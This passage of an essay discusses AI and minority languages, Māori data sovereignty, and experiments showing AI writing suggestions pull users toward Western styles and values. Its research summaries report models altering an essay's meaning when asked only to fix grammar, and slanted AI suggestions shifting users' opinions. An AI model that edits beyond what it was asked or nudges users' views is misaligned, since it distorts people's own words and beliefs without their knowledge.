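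One drawback of translation is that immigrants who can read everything in English or Polish have less reason to learn Icelandic, and Icelanders will keep switching to English with them. Immigrants now make up 21 percent of the population, up from 2 percent in 1996, according to A*Desk. AI might also help them learn, since a chatbot can wait as long as a beginner needs to find a word, without switching languages, but so far there is better evidence for practice with people. By spring 2026, a project called Íslenskuþorpið ("the Icelandic village") had paired 200 learners with 90 mentors in 75 preschools. DV reports that 73 percent of the mentors and preschool heads who answered a survey had noticed considerable or great progress. They were assessing their own project, but learners who can talk to their colleagues also gain something that translation doesn't provide.

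Avoiding the sacrifice has cost fairly little money. The first programme's 14 million euros comes to 35 euros per resident, or 7 euros a year. The cost per speaker is still higher for small languages, because building a speech recogniser costs about as much for a small language as for a large one. The same sum would come to 16 cents each for some 90 million German speakers. A poor country with 400,000 speakers of its own language might not be able to afford it, and a minority without a government could not raise a tax to fund it. Iceland will also have to keep paying, since each new kind of AI product may need its own data and tests.

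The larger sacrifices are probably teachers' time and everyday patience. Teaching an adult Icelandic costs far more than 35 euros, and Iceland has over 70,000 immigrants. Everyone else has to put up with slower conversations, and perhaps with software slightly worse than the English version. Most Icelanders may well think this is worthwhile, but they decide it each time they open an application, and nobody keeps track of the combined effect of those decisions.

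The government could start by surveying people every year about which language they use with AI, by age and task, and asking companies that want its cooperation to publish the share of Icelandic users' requests that are in Icelandic. If 15-year-olds used Icelandic for 70 percent of their schoolwork with AI one year and 50 percent two years later, parliament would have a warning while it could still act.

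## Māori speech recordings and a community that set its own terms

Iceland has mostly let foreign companies use its recordings and texts, but Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, turned away technology companies that wanted the recordings it had collected of te reo Māori (the Māori language). It used them to build its own speech recognition instead. It was acting on the principle of data sovereignty, which holds that a people or community should decide how data about it, or made by it, are used.

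Māori make up about 17 percent of New Zealand's population. Kukutai (2024) writes in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the state suppressed their language for decades and that Māori have been working to revive it since the 1970s. This history helps explain the refusal. In *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, Gazibara quotes Peter-Lucas Jones, now Te Hiku's chief executive, as saying that people had beaten the language out of his community's grandparents and that companies now "want to sell our language back to us as a service".

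### From cassettes to a speech model

Te Hiku started as a radio station in 1990 and belongs jointly to five iwi (tribes). Its archive includes about 1,000 hours of speech by native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. In May 2013 the station met elders and other native speakers to decide what to do with such material. The elders wanted it online, where more of their people could hear it. This mattered because 84 percent of the members of these iwi live outside the Far North, as Te Hiku reports in *HE REO TUKU IHO, HE REO ORA* (2022).

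YouTube or Facebook would have hosted the recordings for free, but Google's terms allowed it to make new products from whatever people uploaded, which could include training a speech system and selling it. Te Hiku therefore built its own website, which opened in 2014.

Recordings are hard to search without transcripts, and typing out thousands of hours by hand was too slow. In 2018, with a state grant, Te Hiku set out to teach a computer to transcribe them. Speech recognition software learns from audio matched with the exact words, so Te Hiku explained the project to elders and asked them to come in and read phrases aloud. It needed far more voices, so that same year it launched a public competition through an app, as The Spinoff reports. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech, an average of about seven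 minutes per person.

In 2019 Te Hiku won a second, much longer grant for Papa Reo, a project to build language tools that speakers of other small languages could also use. The government agreed to fund it for seven years from 2020, and it was the only project in its funding round not run by a university. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, lists 15 million dollars in funding among its achievements. If these are New Zealand dollars, the sum is somewhat less than Iceland planned to spend on its first language technology programme.

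The resulting model transcribes te reo with 92 percent accuracy and speech that mixes te reo and English with 82 percent accuracy. Te Hiku trained it on eight NVIDIA chips in a building that Mahelona calls "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling".

### How the commercial models compare

Jones said in September 2024 that Te Hiku's tools were better at transcribing te reo than those of the big technology companies. The best available figures for other companies' tools come from ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, a sales page that gives error rates on FLEURS, a standard test of sentences read aloud in about a hundred languages. ElevenLabs' own 2025 model, Scribe v1, got 15.6 percent of Māori words wrong, compared with 36.5 percent for OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and 42.3 percent for Google's Gemini Flash 2.

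If 92 percent accuracy means 92 correct words in 100, Te Hiku's transcript of a 1,000-word interview would contain 80 errors, Scribe's 156 and Whisper's 365. This comparison is rough because Te Hiku's figure comes from a different test. ElevenLabs is also not a neutral judge, and it advertises a 3.1 percent error rate on FLEURS that contradicts its own table. Te Hiku's lead over Whisper is still large enough that it would probably remain in a fair test, but its lead over Scribe might not.

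Commercial models have improved quickly since then, and there seems to be no public test of Te Hiku's model against those of 2026 on the same recordings. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes the university's plan to check a home-grown transcription tool against human transcripts of recordings in its Māori and Pacific archive. It would not be hard to test the commercial models on the same recordings.

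### The guardianship licence

Te Hiku shares its tools under what it calls a kaitiakitanga licence. *Kaitiakitanga* roughly means guardianship, and it includes duties to ancestors and descendants as well as to the living. Te Hiku holds the recordings as a guardian. Contributors keep ownership of what they gave, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025), and Te Hiku uses *tikanga*, or Māori custom, to decide on requests for access.

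Anyone who wants to connect their own software to Te Hiku's speech tools must first sign a legally binding agreement. Kukutai explains that the agreement bars them from using the tools for surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language data, mining Māori data, or anything else that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. A museum could therefore transcribe its interviews with local families, but a company could not run years of Māori radio through the software and train its own model on the transcripts.

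Te Hiku doesn't publish everything the way open-source projects do. It says most Māori lack the resources to use an open release. Large companies have the money and computers to use one, so they would gain most.

Under the licence, any benefit from the data also goes back to its source, and Te Hiku reinvests it in the language. If a broadcaster paid for transcripts, the money might fund more recordings or lessons, but a woman who read 80 phrases in 2018 should not expect payment. The licence gives no formula for this, and Te Hiku says that the licence will evolve "as we see fit". Contributors are trusting the organisation more than a fixed text. That trust is reasonable because their families have listened to the station for thirty years, but it would be safer if Te Hiku promised to consult them before any major change.

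Te Hiku has accepted similar conditions from others. In December 2023 it signed an agreement with RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, which had never opened its archive for the development of AI tools. Ngā Taonga, the national audiovisual archive that looks after the recordings, then discussed the plan with Māori individuals and iwi, online and in person. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) gives the terms that came out of these talks. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings, and Te Hiku receives only unrestricted material that RNZ has already broadcast. It may reuse the recordings only in ways the parties have agreed. The parties will also review whether the tools get better at handling dialects and names that people no longer use.

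### Why one person's consent is not enough

Te Hiku asked the elders for permission before it asked each contributor. The computer scientist Kevin Shedlock told The Spinoff that the reason for involving the group is that many people hold information about a family, clan or tribe at once, which makes it collective.

A woman who uploads her family tree may reveal the parentage of 200 cousins, and she can't consent on their behalf. Speech recordings raise the same problem less obviously. If fifty people from one valley donate recordings, a developer can build a model that transcribes the valley's dialect, and somebody can then use it on the calls of neighbours who refused to take part. The fifty have decided for everyone, so collective consent seems necessary. Individual consent is still needed, since a tribe's agreement would be a poor reason to copy the voice of a member who objects.

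The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) sets a demanding standard for collective consent, which must be free, prior and informed. This means that nobody pressures the group, the request comes before the decision, and the group knows what it is agreeing to. Article 19 requires states to seek this consent by consulting Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 11 requires states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent. Article 31, which Te Hiku cites, adds a right to control traditional knowledge and oral traditions. The Declaration isn't a binding treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether a duty to seek consent gives a people a veto. New Zealand voted against it in 2007 and endorsed it in 2010.

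Te Hiku meets this standard better than most governments do. People volunteered, and the elders met years before anyone trained a model. By contrast, Amsterdam had been designing its fraud algorithm for about two years before the welfare recipients' council heard of it. The "informed" part is the hardest for any AI project, because few people who read phrases into an app in 2018 could have foreseen how well software would soon imitate a voice. Te Hiku can ask them again about a new use, which is much harder for a company that collected its recordings from the web and doesn't know who the speakers are.

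### Companies that never signed

A licence binds only the people who agree to it. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. That audio included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). Te Hiku's team responded in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Their main questions were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data and who gave it the right to build on that data and release the result (quoted in Willison, 2023).

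On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a user proposed that OpenAI work with Māori on how their data may be used, then retrain Whisper without te reo and release it again (mmitchell, in *Māori language governance & removal*). Even if OpenAI had done so, anyone who had already downloaded the old version could have kept using it.

New Zealand law offers little help. Kukutai notes that the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise the privacy of groups. The Treaty of Waitangi, signed in 1840 and widely considered the country's founding document, upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures, and the law recognises the Māori language as one. But the Treaty is an agreement with the Crown, and a software company in California is not a party to it. The government's advice to businesses, data.govt.nz's *Maori data and AI guidance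 for business*, describes Māori data sovereignty as a right to collect and own data and to choose who uses it, but ignoring this advice is not in itself illegal. Taiuru (2025) reports in *My View* that the Cabinet has chosen light regulation of AI and prefers existing mechanisms to a separate AI law.

Te Hiku's supporters can reply that the licence still protects the most useful material. A company that copies old broadcasts from the web does not get 300 hours of speech matched to the right words, or the help of people who know the dialects. OpenAI had more than four times as many hours of Māori audio, yet a later version of Whisper got over a third of the words wrong. Jones attributes Te Hiku's better results to the quality of its data and of its relationships with the people who provide the data. This advantage may not last, because Scribe's much lower error rate suggests companies can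 improve without Te Hiku's help.

In October 2025 a group of iwi leaders tried to get the state to adopt stronger safeguards. Their data organisation, Te Kāhui Raraunga, published a framework for AI that uses Māori data. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports that the framework calls for regular bias checks, clear accountability, openness about algorithms, and the ability to change or leave a system that turns out to be prejudiced. It also recommends that the government adopt a single AI policy, an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. Kirikowhai Mikaere, the framework's lead technician, said people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI, and should know to ask for free and prior consent.

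The framework can't stop a foreign company from copying a broadcast. It could have more effect on government agencies, which hold health, school and welfare records that the public can't download. Ministries that adopted it could refuse to buy AI systems from companies that can't say where their Māori data came from. In August 2026 the Human Rights Commission urged the government to put Māori data sovereignty and the Treaty at the centre of AI policy, in a report covered by RNZ's *Human Rights Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* (2026). But adoption has been slow. According to a workshop notice from ARANZ, the country's association of archivists, no local council has put any framework for Māori data sovereignty into practice.

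Data sovereignty can also mean obtaining data from the state. During the COVID-19 pandemic, iwi used a platform run by Te Kāhui Raraunga to see Māori vaccination rates block by block, and sent their outreach teams where rates were low. Collective control of the data directly served public health, with no obvious sacrifice by anyone.

### Who speaks for the group

New Zealand has more than 100 iwi, and Te Hiku answers to five of them. Most members of those five live elsewhere and may rarely deal with Te Hiku. A decision by elders at one meeting is good evidence of what the elders wanted, but weaker evidence of what a 20-year-old in Auckland wants from her phone.

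Some of these disagreements are public. At an Indigenous technology summit in Wellington in November 2026, the author Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes said that young people need to be included when leaders make decisions about AI. In Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), she also warns that big companies reduce the dialects of te reo to one standard form. A single national model built by Māori could do the same, which is a good reason for the dialect review in the RNZ agreement. Researchers at Tikanga in Technology have examined whether a privacy framework written for Māori in general is useful to one *hapū*, or clan, in the Waikato region. Taiuru questions whether "Māori data" is a suitable term, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's.

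Every collective decision overrules somebody, and a company that takes recordings from the web consults nobody, but this reply shows only that Te Hiku does better than OpenAI did. A stronger reply is that other groups can make their own choices. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng have built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, using about 2,200 sentences from one expert speaker. Other iwi could adapt it to their own dialects. Google helped pay for the work with an unrestricted award (Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026)).

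Collective control is easiest to defend for a shared archive, where many people have a stake in every recording. It is much harder to defend if leaders try to stop a member from giving recordings of her own voice to a company of her choice. Her gift may affect her neighbours slightly, but a ban would restrict what she may do with her own speech.

### The cost of saying no

Jones has called it unacceptable that global companies still lag in pronouncing te reo, according to RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024). A critic could answer that Google would do better if it had Te Hiku's recordings. Withholding them does a little harm to every driver who hears a mangled place name and every child who learns the wrong pronunciation from a phone, and most of these people had no part in the decision.

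But Te Hiku's refusal to sell the rights to its data doesn't rule out cooperation. It already offers its speech tools to outsiders who accept its terms, and by September 2024 RNZ was working to build them into its own systems. A map company could ask for an agreement limited to place names, with a regular review and no right to use the recordings for anything else. A company that turned down such terms would share the blame for the poor pronunciation.

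Te Hiku's position is weaker for general chatbots. A Māori speaker who wants help with a tax form or a chemistry question needs a model that knows both the subject and te reo, and no small broadcaster can train one that competes with the largest companies' models. Speakers will use those models, so refusing all cooperation with the companies could add to the domain loss that the elders wanted to prevent. It would make sense for Te Hiku to keep the archive closed but help companies test and correct their models' Māori, because testing reveals far less of the data than training does.

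### Hula and Tetun

Few communities could raise 15 million dollars. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes how some of the roughly 10,000 speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, built a platform to collect translations, spending less than 20 US dollars on the technology. The idea came from a WhatsApp group whose members wondered whether AI could speed up the translation of the Bible. One member, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, built the site with AI coding tools.

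By March 2026, 77 translators had produced 12,124 pairs of English and Hula sentences, and four reviewers from the community had checked their work. Hula people in the cities, who often have more money but use the language less, pay into a prize fund for translators in the village. At the current rate of 0.10 kina a sentence, the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina, or roughly 300 US dollars.

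Tetun, the most widely shared language of Timor-Leste, has just over a million speakers. University researchers worked with a local health organisation, Maluk Timor, on Tulun, a tool that translates teaching material for nurses and other health workers into Tetun. Ordinary translation software produces a draft, and Google's Gemini corrects it using the organisation's medical glossary and past translations. In *TULUN*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) scored the results from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched human translations. The draft alone scored 35.8, Gemini alone 44.6 and the combination 47.9. Local knowledge improved the translations, but much of the improvement over the draft came from a large company's model. Staff can edit the glossary themselves, though only one person from Maluk Timor took part in the usability study.

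The Conversation concluded in September 2026 that AI has cut costs enough for communities to build and own such tools without outside funding. The Hula project supports this claim for data collection. But it does not yet have a translation or speech model, the kind of tool Te Hiku spent most of its effort on, and Tulun needed university researchers. Developers can try to save money by automatically translating existing English data, as *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) does with medical questions in Tetun, but somebody still has to check the results. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals assessed a sample of 100 translated texts for that project.

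These cheaper projects also depend on an outside company, which Te Hiku tried to avoid. The Hula community decides who may use its translations but stores them in Firebase, a Google database service. An administrator can export the approved translations, so the community could move them if Google changed its terms.

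## An experiment on AI writing suggestions and cultural style

Te Hiku and the Hula translators want to keep a language in use. Even when people keep their language, AI might change how they write in it by nudging them towards another country's phrases and habits. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested this in a controlled experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans, all writing in English. It appeared as a preprint in 2024, so it is an early result about a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

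### Four short texts

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research, and kept only those who had lived in one country all their lives. Each participant wrote at least 50 words on their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, plus an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The first three topics prompt people to mention things from their own culture. The researchers hoped the email would reveal values that people express without noticing, such as deference to a superior.

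They randomly assigned participants to write with or without AI. The final groups were 36 Indians and 29 Americans with AI, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans without it. Whenever someone with AI paused for a tenth of a second, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey, much as Gmail does. Participants could press Tab to accept the words or keep typing to dismiss them. The model had the topic but no instruction to favour any culture. Yet the first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

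Indian participants used the suggestions more than Americans did. In an average task, they accepted 25 percent of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19 percent for Americans, and 53 percent of their finished text came from the model, compared with 42 percent for Americans. They also edited suggestions in slightly more of their tasks.

### Who gained more

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more from the AI, but this is true only in a narrow sense. With suggestions, the average Indian finished a task in 180 seconds instead of 278, a saving of 35 percent. The average American took 161 seconds instead of 232, a saving of 30 percent. The difference between the two savings could easily be due to chance.

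The American advantage appears when the researchers divide each writer's speed, in words per second, by the number of suggestions she accepted. On this measure, Indians got significantly less from each suggestion. This may be because the suggestions suited them less well, so they had to accept and correct more of them to save the same time. But the measure also exaggerates the difference. Suppose two people both write 0.3 words per second, and one accepts three suggestions while the other accepts six. The first scores 0.1 and the second 0.05, even if the AI saved them the same amount of time. The researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It is safer to say that both groups saved time, and that Indians let the AI write more of their text to do so.

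### How Indian writing changed

The researchers used software that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning and wording. They then scored the similarity of the lists for pairs of texts on the same topic, with 1 as the highest possible score. Average similarity between Indians' and Americans' texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Texts from the same country also became more alike, though the increase was smaller.

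These figures do not show who moved towards whom, so the researchers compared Indians who used AI with Americans who did not, and Americans who used it with Indians who did not. In both cases the texts were more alike than when nobody used AI, but the effect was nearly twice as large when the Indians used it (0.22 standard deviations against 0.12). GPT-4o seems to have moved both groups towards one style, closer to the way Americans already wrote. Both effects are small, and some of the difference may come from Indians accepting more suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues reasonably answer that heavier reliance is part of how such tools affect a culture, but this leaves open how much of the change comes from the model's Western leaning.

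They also trained a simple program to guess each writer's country. It was right for 90.6 percent of the texts written without AI suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. For the leave emails, which rarely mention dishes or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9 percent to 60 percent. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for 55 percent of those emails, so the program could hardly tell the two groups apart, though it had only 65 emails to work with.

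One Indian who wrote about the festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who used AI, called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", with new clothes and gifts. The second text also mentions lamps and fireworks, so it is hardly American, but much of it could also describe Christmas. Someone writing about biryani without AI specified the Malabar style and a date chutney, while someone using AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these texts, so we can't know what the writers who used AI would have written without it.

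There is little evidence that the AI changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians with AI named sushi as their favourite food, and none did without it. But if three of the 60 Indians preferred sushi anyway, there was about a one in five chance that all three would end up in the AI group. Without AI, 54 percent of Indians chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44 percent with it, a difference that could also be due to chance in groups this small.

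The AI reduced grammatical errors by about as much for Indians as for Americans, and the reduction was statistically significant only for Americans, so the AI was not simply correcting the Indians' English. It did make the Indians' vocabulary more varied, raising it to the American level, and some of them may have welcomed that.

### Whole drafts and newer models

Later experiments confirm that people accept many of a model's suggestions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for 149 Indians and Americans, again using GPT-4o. The AI wrote 44 percent of the Indians' text and 18 percent of the Americans', a wider gap than in the original experiment.

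In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) used newer models and offered complete drafts. The participants, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, wrote to a boss in their own language to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. Each wrote one email without a draft, one with a direct draft and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. The drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

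The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. Without AI, Japanese writers used more of them than Americans did. The direct draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.7, and the indirect draft raised the American count by 4.9. Drafts that suited the writer's own culture changed the count by about 0.5 or less. Depending on the draft, Americans can therefore shift towards Japanese norms of politeness as readily as Japanese writers shift towards American ones.

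These numbers mainly reflect how little people edit. Between 87 and 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the emails were almost bound to keep its style. Sakai and colleagues also picked the most contrasting drafts, so ordinary ones would probably have less effect. The models already adapt somewhat, since their drafts contained 10.5 markers per 100 words when prompted in Japanese and 7.8 when prompted in English.

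AI models may also change a writer's meaning when they edit her work. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku edit 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. The models altered the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar. Their edits changed the essays more than the students' own revisions had, and mostly in the same direction. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for these cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's version reversed that reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

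Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Those who let the model write much of their essay took a neutral position far more often, and more of them felt the result was not in their own voice. But they had chosen to rely on it that much, and some may have cared less about the question to begin with.

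### Whether it helps to name a culture

Newer models still lean towards Western values. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of people from ten countries. The dilemmas included arranged marriage and parents' wishes about a career. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1, for putting the group first, to 5, for putting the individual first. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the same countries' answers to the World Values Survey, a large international poll, even though nearly all the prompts named the country or used its language. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, perhaps because the models had learned an old stereotype of the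 Japanese as group-minded.

Advice differs from survey answers, so the exact size of the gap means little. An adviser also shouldn't always agree with the local majority. For example, some of the widest gaps concerned women's careers after marriage, and a woman who asks a chatbot whether to keep working after her wedding may already know the majority view.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models, including Chinese ones and one built for Arabic. All ten models that answered enough questions leaned toward self-expression, a value that surveys associate with Western countries. But changing the tone of a prompt could shift a model's position by about as much as real countries differ from each other, so a single model's exact position is not very informative.

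Users can tell a model where they come from, which helps a little. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which naming a nationality brought later GPT models closer to the values of 71 to 81 percent of countries but did not remove the Western default. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) measured how much closer prompts brought a model's answers to people's, using 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of country and language. For each kind of prompt, the table shows how much of the gap it closed between a model's ordinary English answers and people's survey answers. A minus sign means the gap grew.

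| Model | Local language only | User names her country | Model predicts what a person from the country would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 11% |

All the models except Claude contain more information about other countries' opinions than they use when someone from those countries asks a question. Holding back may be right, since a user who mentions her country isn't asking the model to agree with her compatriots. But even the best result leaves about four-fifths of the gap open. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports gains that depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

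Naming a nationality may help even less with stories. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone reconnects with a small community after a minor, peaceful conflict. And as Agarwal and colleagues point out, people using autocomplete inside another program usually have nowhere to name their culture.

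### Evidence outside experiments

AI may already affect how people talk. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT wrote, but *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found the same trend in 22 million words of unscripted conversation. This is good evidence that habits from AI reach people's own speech, but picking up "delve" is about as small a loss as picking up a word from a television series.

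Part of the convergence began before chatbots. A program can often guess a scientist's native language from her English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) compares papers from three periods and finds that the program's score fell by 10 to 12 percentage points overall. The largest drop coincided with better machine translation, and the drop after chatbots arrived was small enough to be due to chance. Chinese authors remained as recognisable as before or became more so, possibly because they use Chinese AI tools.

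Some reports of homogenization online may also be measurement errors. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths, and one common similarity score rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. Comment length also accounted for most of the apparent effect in an earlier study by Liu, which had suggested that American conservatives began to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared. This objection applies less to the Indian and American texts because all four groups wrote about the same amount.

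### What a single session can show

Agarwal and colleagues tested people in a single session, with no follow-up. An Indian participant who wrote a bland paragraph about Diwali for two dollars may still have lit the lamps that year and told her children why. The participants were also unusual, since 85 percent of the Indians had a degree and all of them did paid research tasks in English. To show lasting change, researchers would have to compare people's unaided writing before and after months of using AI.

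There is some evidence that AI suggestions affect people's opinions as well as their writing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions with deliberately slanted suggestions. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A survey straight after the task can't show a lasting change either, but opinions on such matters are closer to a person's identity than the wording of an email.

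Many people would see nothing wrong with the drift itself, because cultures have always borrowed from each other. One Indian participant, who wrote without AI and praised biryani, noted that the Mughals had supposedly brought the dish to India, and all the participants were writing in a language that the British had brought. Jeremy Waldron thinks people can build good lives from many cultures, so he would probably not object to sushi. Writing in a second language is also tiring, and people may value saving a minute and a half on a short text. An Indian engineer applying for a job in Texas may want to sound American, and a tool that made her sound Indian would annoy her.

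This is a persuasive defence of each person's choice, but a less persuasive one of the combined result. Earlier borrowing went in many directions, and people adapted what they took. A popular model can offer similar phrases to millions of people at once, and Sakai and colleagues found that most users barely edit the suggestions.

### Whether accepting a suggestion is consent

Participants in the original experiment rejected almost nine in ten suggestions, usually by continuing to type. An Indian participant who pressed Tab therefore explicitly consented to a few words, but not to Indian English becoming more American, because nobody had told her about that effect and she could not see it on her own screen. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ideas from AI made individual stories better but more alike. Each writer can see that her own story has improved,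 but she would have to read everyone else's to notice the resemblance. As with the ten small reforms, people's separate agreements don't show that the group accepts their combined effect.

People may also choose differently when they know more. Gao and colleagues showed some participants a chart of the AI's supposed values before they wrote, and the AI's share of the text fell from 36 percent to 24 percent. Two other versions, which first asked participants about their own values, had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so the chart may have worked only as a reminder to be careful. Still, if one chart can cut reliance on the AI by a third, people's acceptance of suggestions without the chart is poor evidence of what they want.

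People can refuse AI writing suggestions if the tool makes it easy. In the email experiment, participants had to click a button to get a draft, and 36 percent of Americans and 3 percent of Japanese did not click it in at least one of the two tasks. One American wanted to write "from how I really felt". Clicking a button to get a draft is better evidence of consent than using a tool that is already on, as Agarwal and colleagues say autocomplete is in the Chrome and Edge browsers.

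### A warning from Pakistan

In November 2026 Pakistan's information technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, warned that foreign AI could threaten the country's cultural and religious identity by shaping how young people think. Arab News reports that she cited a comparison between the answers of models such as ChatGPT and the outlook of a young white man in California. "Who is curating this reality for all of us?" she asked. Her government is working with investors and foreign partners on shared computing infrastructure to make Pakistan less dependent on foreign AI. It is also preparing a data governance policy and a data protection law.

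The research supports part of her warning, since models lean towards Western values and a biased assistant can change people's opinions, at least briefly. It does not show that young people are abandoning their religion or their roots. The planned laws would do little to change the style or values of a foreign chatbot, and the computers will help only if somebody uses them to build or adapt a model that Pakistanis prefer.

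A national model would also have to reflect somebody's idea of Pakistan. The country has many languages and several religious minorities, and a model that gave everyone an officially approved version of its culture could flatten those differences as much as a model built in California. Some Pakistanis who now get individualist advice about marriage from a foreign chatbot might not want their government's advice instead.

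## Ways of asking a whole population for its consent

An Indian writer who accepts an AI's autocomplete suggestion can't consent on behalf of everyone else who writes Indian English. When a sacrifice affects a whole population, someone has to ask that population. A government can presume that people agree unless they object. It can also run an opinion poll, let a small panel decide for everyone, or have an AI system combine many people's views into one statement. These procedures differ in whom they reach, how much those people know about the trade-off, and whether anything changes if they say no.

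### Presumed consent in Iceland

In December 1998 Iceland's parliament passed a law that let a private company, deCODE genetics, build a national database of medical records. The company received exclusive rights for 12 years to run the database and sell access to it. It would also have been able to link the records temporarily with two other collections, one of family trees and one of genetic data (Árnason 2004). The company needed a person's explicit consent to enter her genetic data, but the government presumed consent for medical records, so the company could have those unless she objected.

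The promised benefits resembled those of the health system in the first invented offer. Researchers would find the genes behind common diseases faster, and drug companies would develop better treatments. Árnason and Árnason (2004), in *Informed Democratic Consent?*, report that deCODE would also pay for computers and software in clinics, and that health authorities could use the database without limit for planning. The health minister described these benefits to parliament and mentioned no risks.

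The company had faxed a first draft of the law to the health ministry in September 1997. By February 1998, before parliament had seen a bill, it had signed a $200 million research deal with the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The bill that arrived in April gave people no way to keep their records out. Doctors, scientists and opposition politicians protested, the minister postponed the vote, and over the summer the ministry added a right to opt out.

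Icelanders had six months to opt out before the database could start. Lewis, in *Iceland's Public Supports Database, But Scientists Object*, reports that about 9,000 of the country's 270,000 residents, roughly 3 percent, had opted out by the deadline of 17 June 1999. The Mail & Guardian later put the number at 20,000. At first, people who missed the deadline could only keep new information from being added. deCODE later agreed with the Icelandic Medical Association to let people withdraw information already in the database.

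The other 97 percent had not necessarily agreed. In polls at the time, usually about three-quarters of people supported the database. If the same was true of all residents, about 67,000 people did not support it, more than seven times as many as had opted out by the deadline. Some of them were presumably undecided, and others never got round to filling in the form. Árnason and Árnason point out that people with mental illness or addictions, who may be least able to deal with paperwork, would have gone into the database by default.

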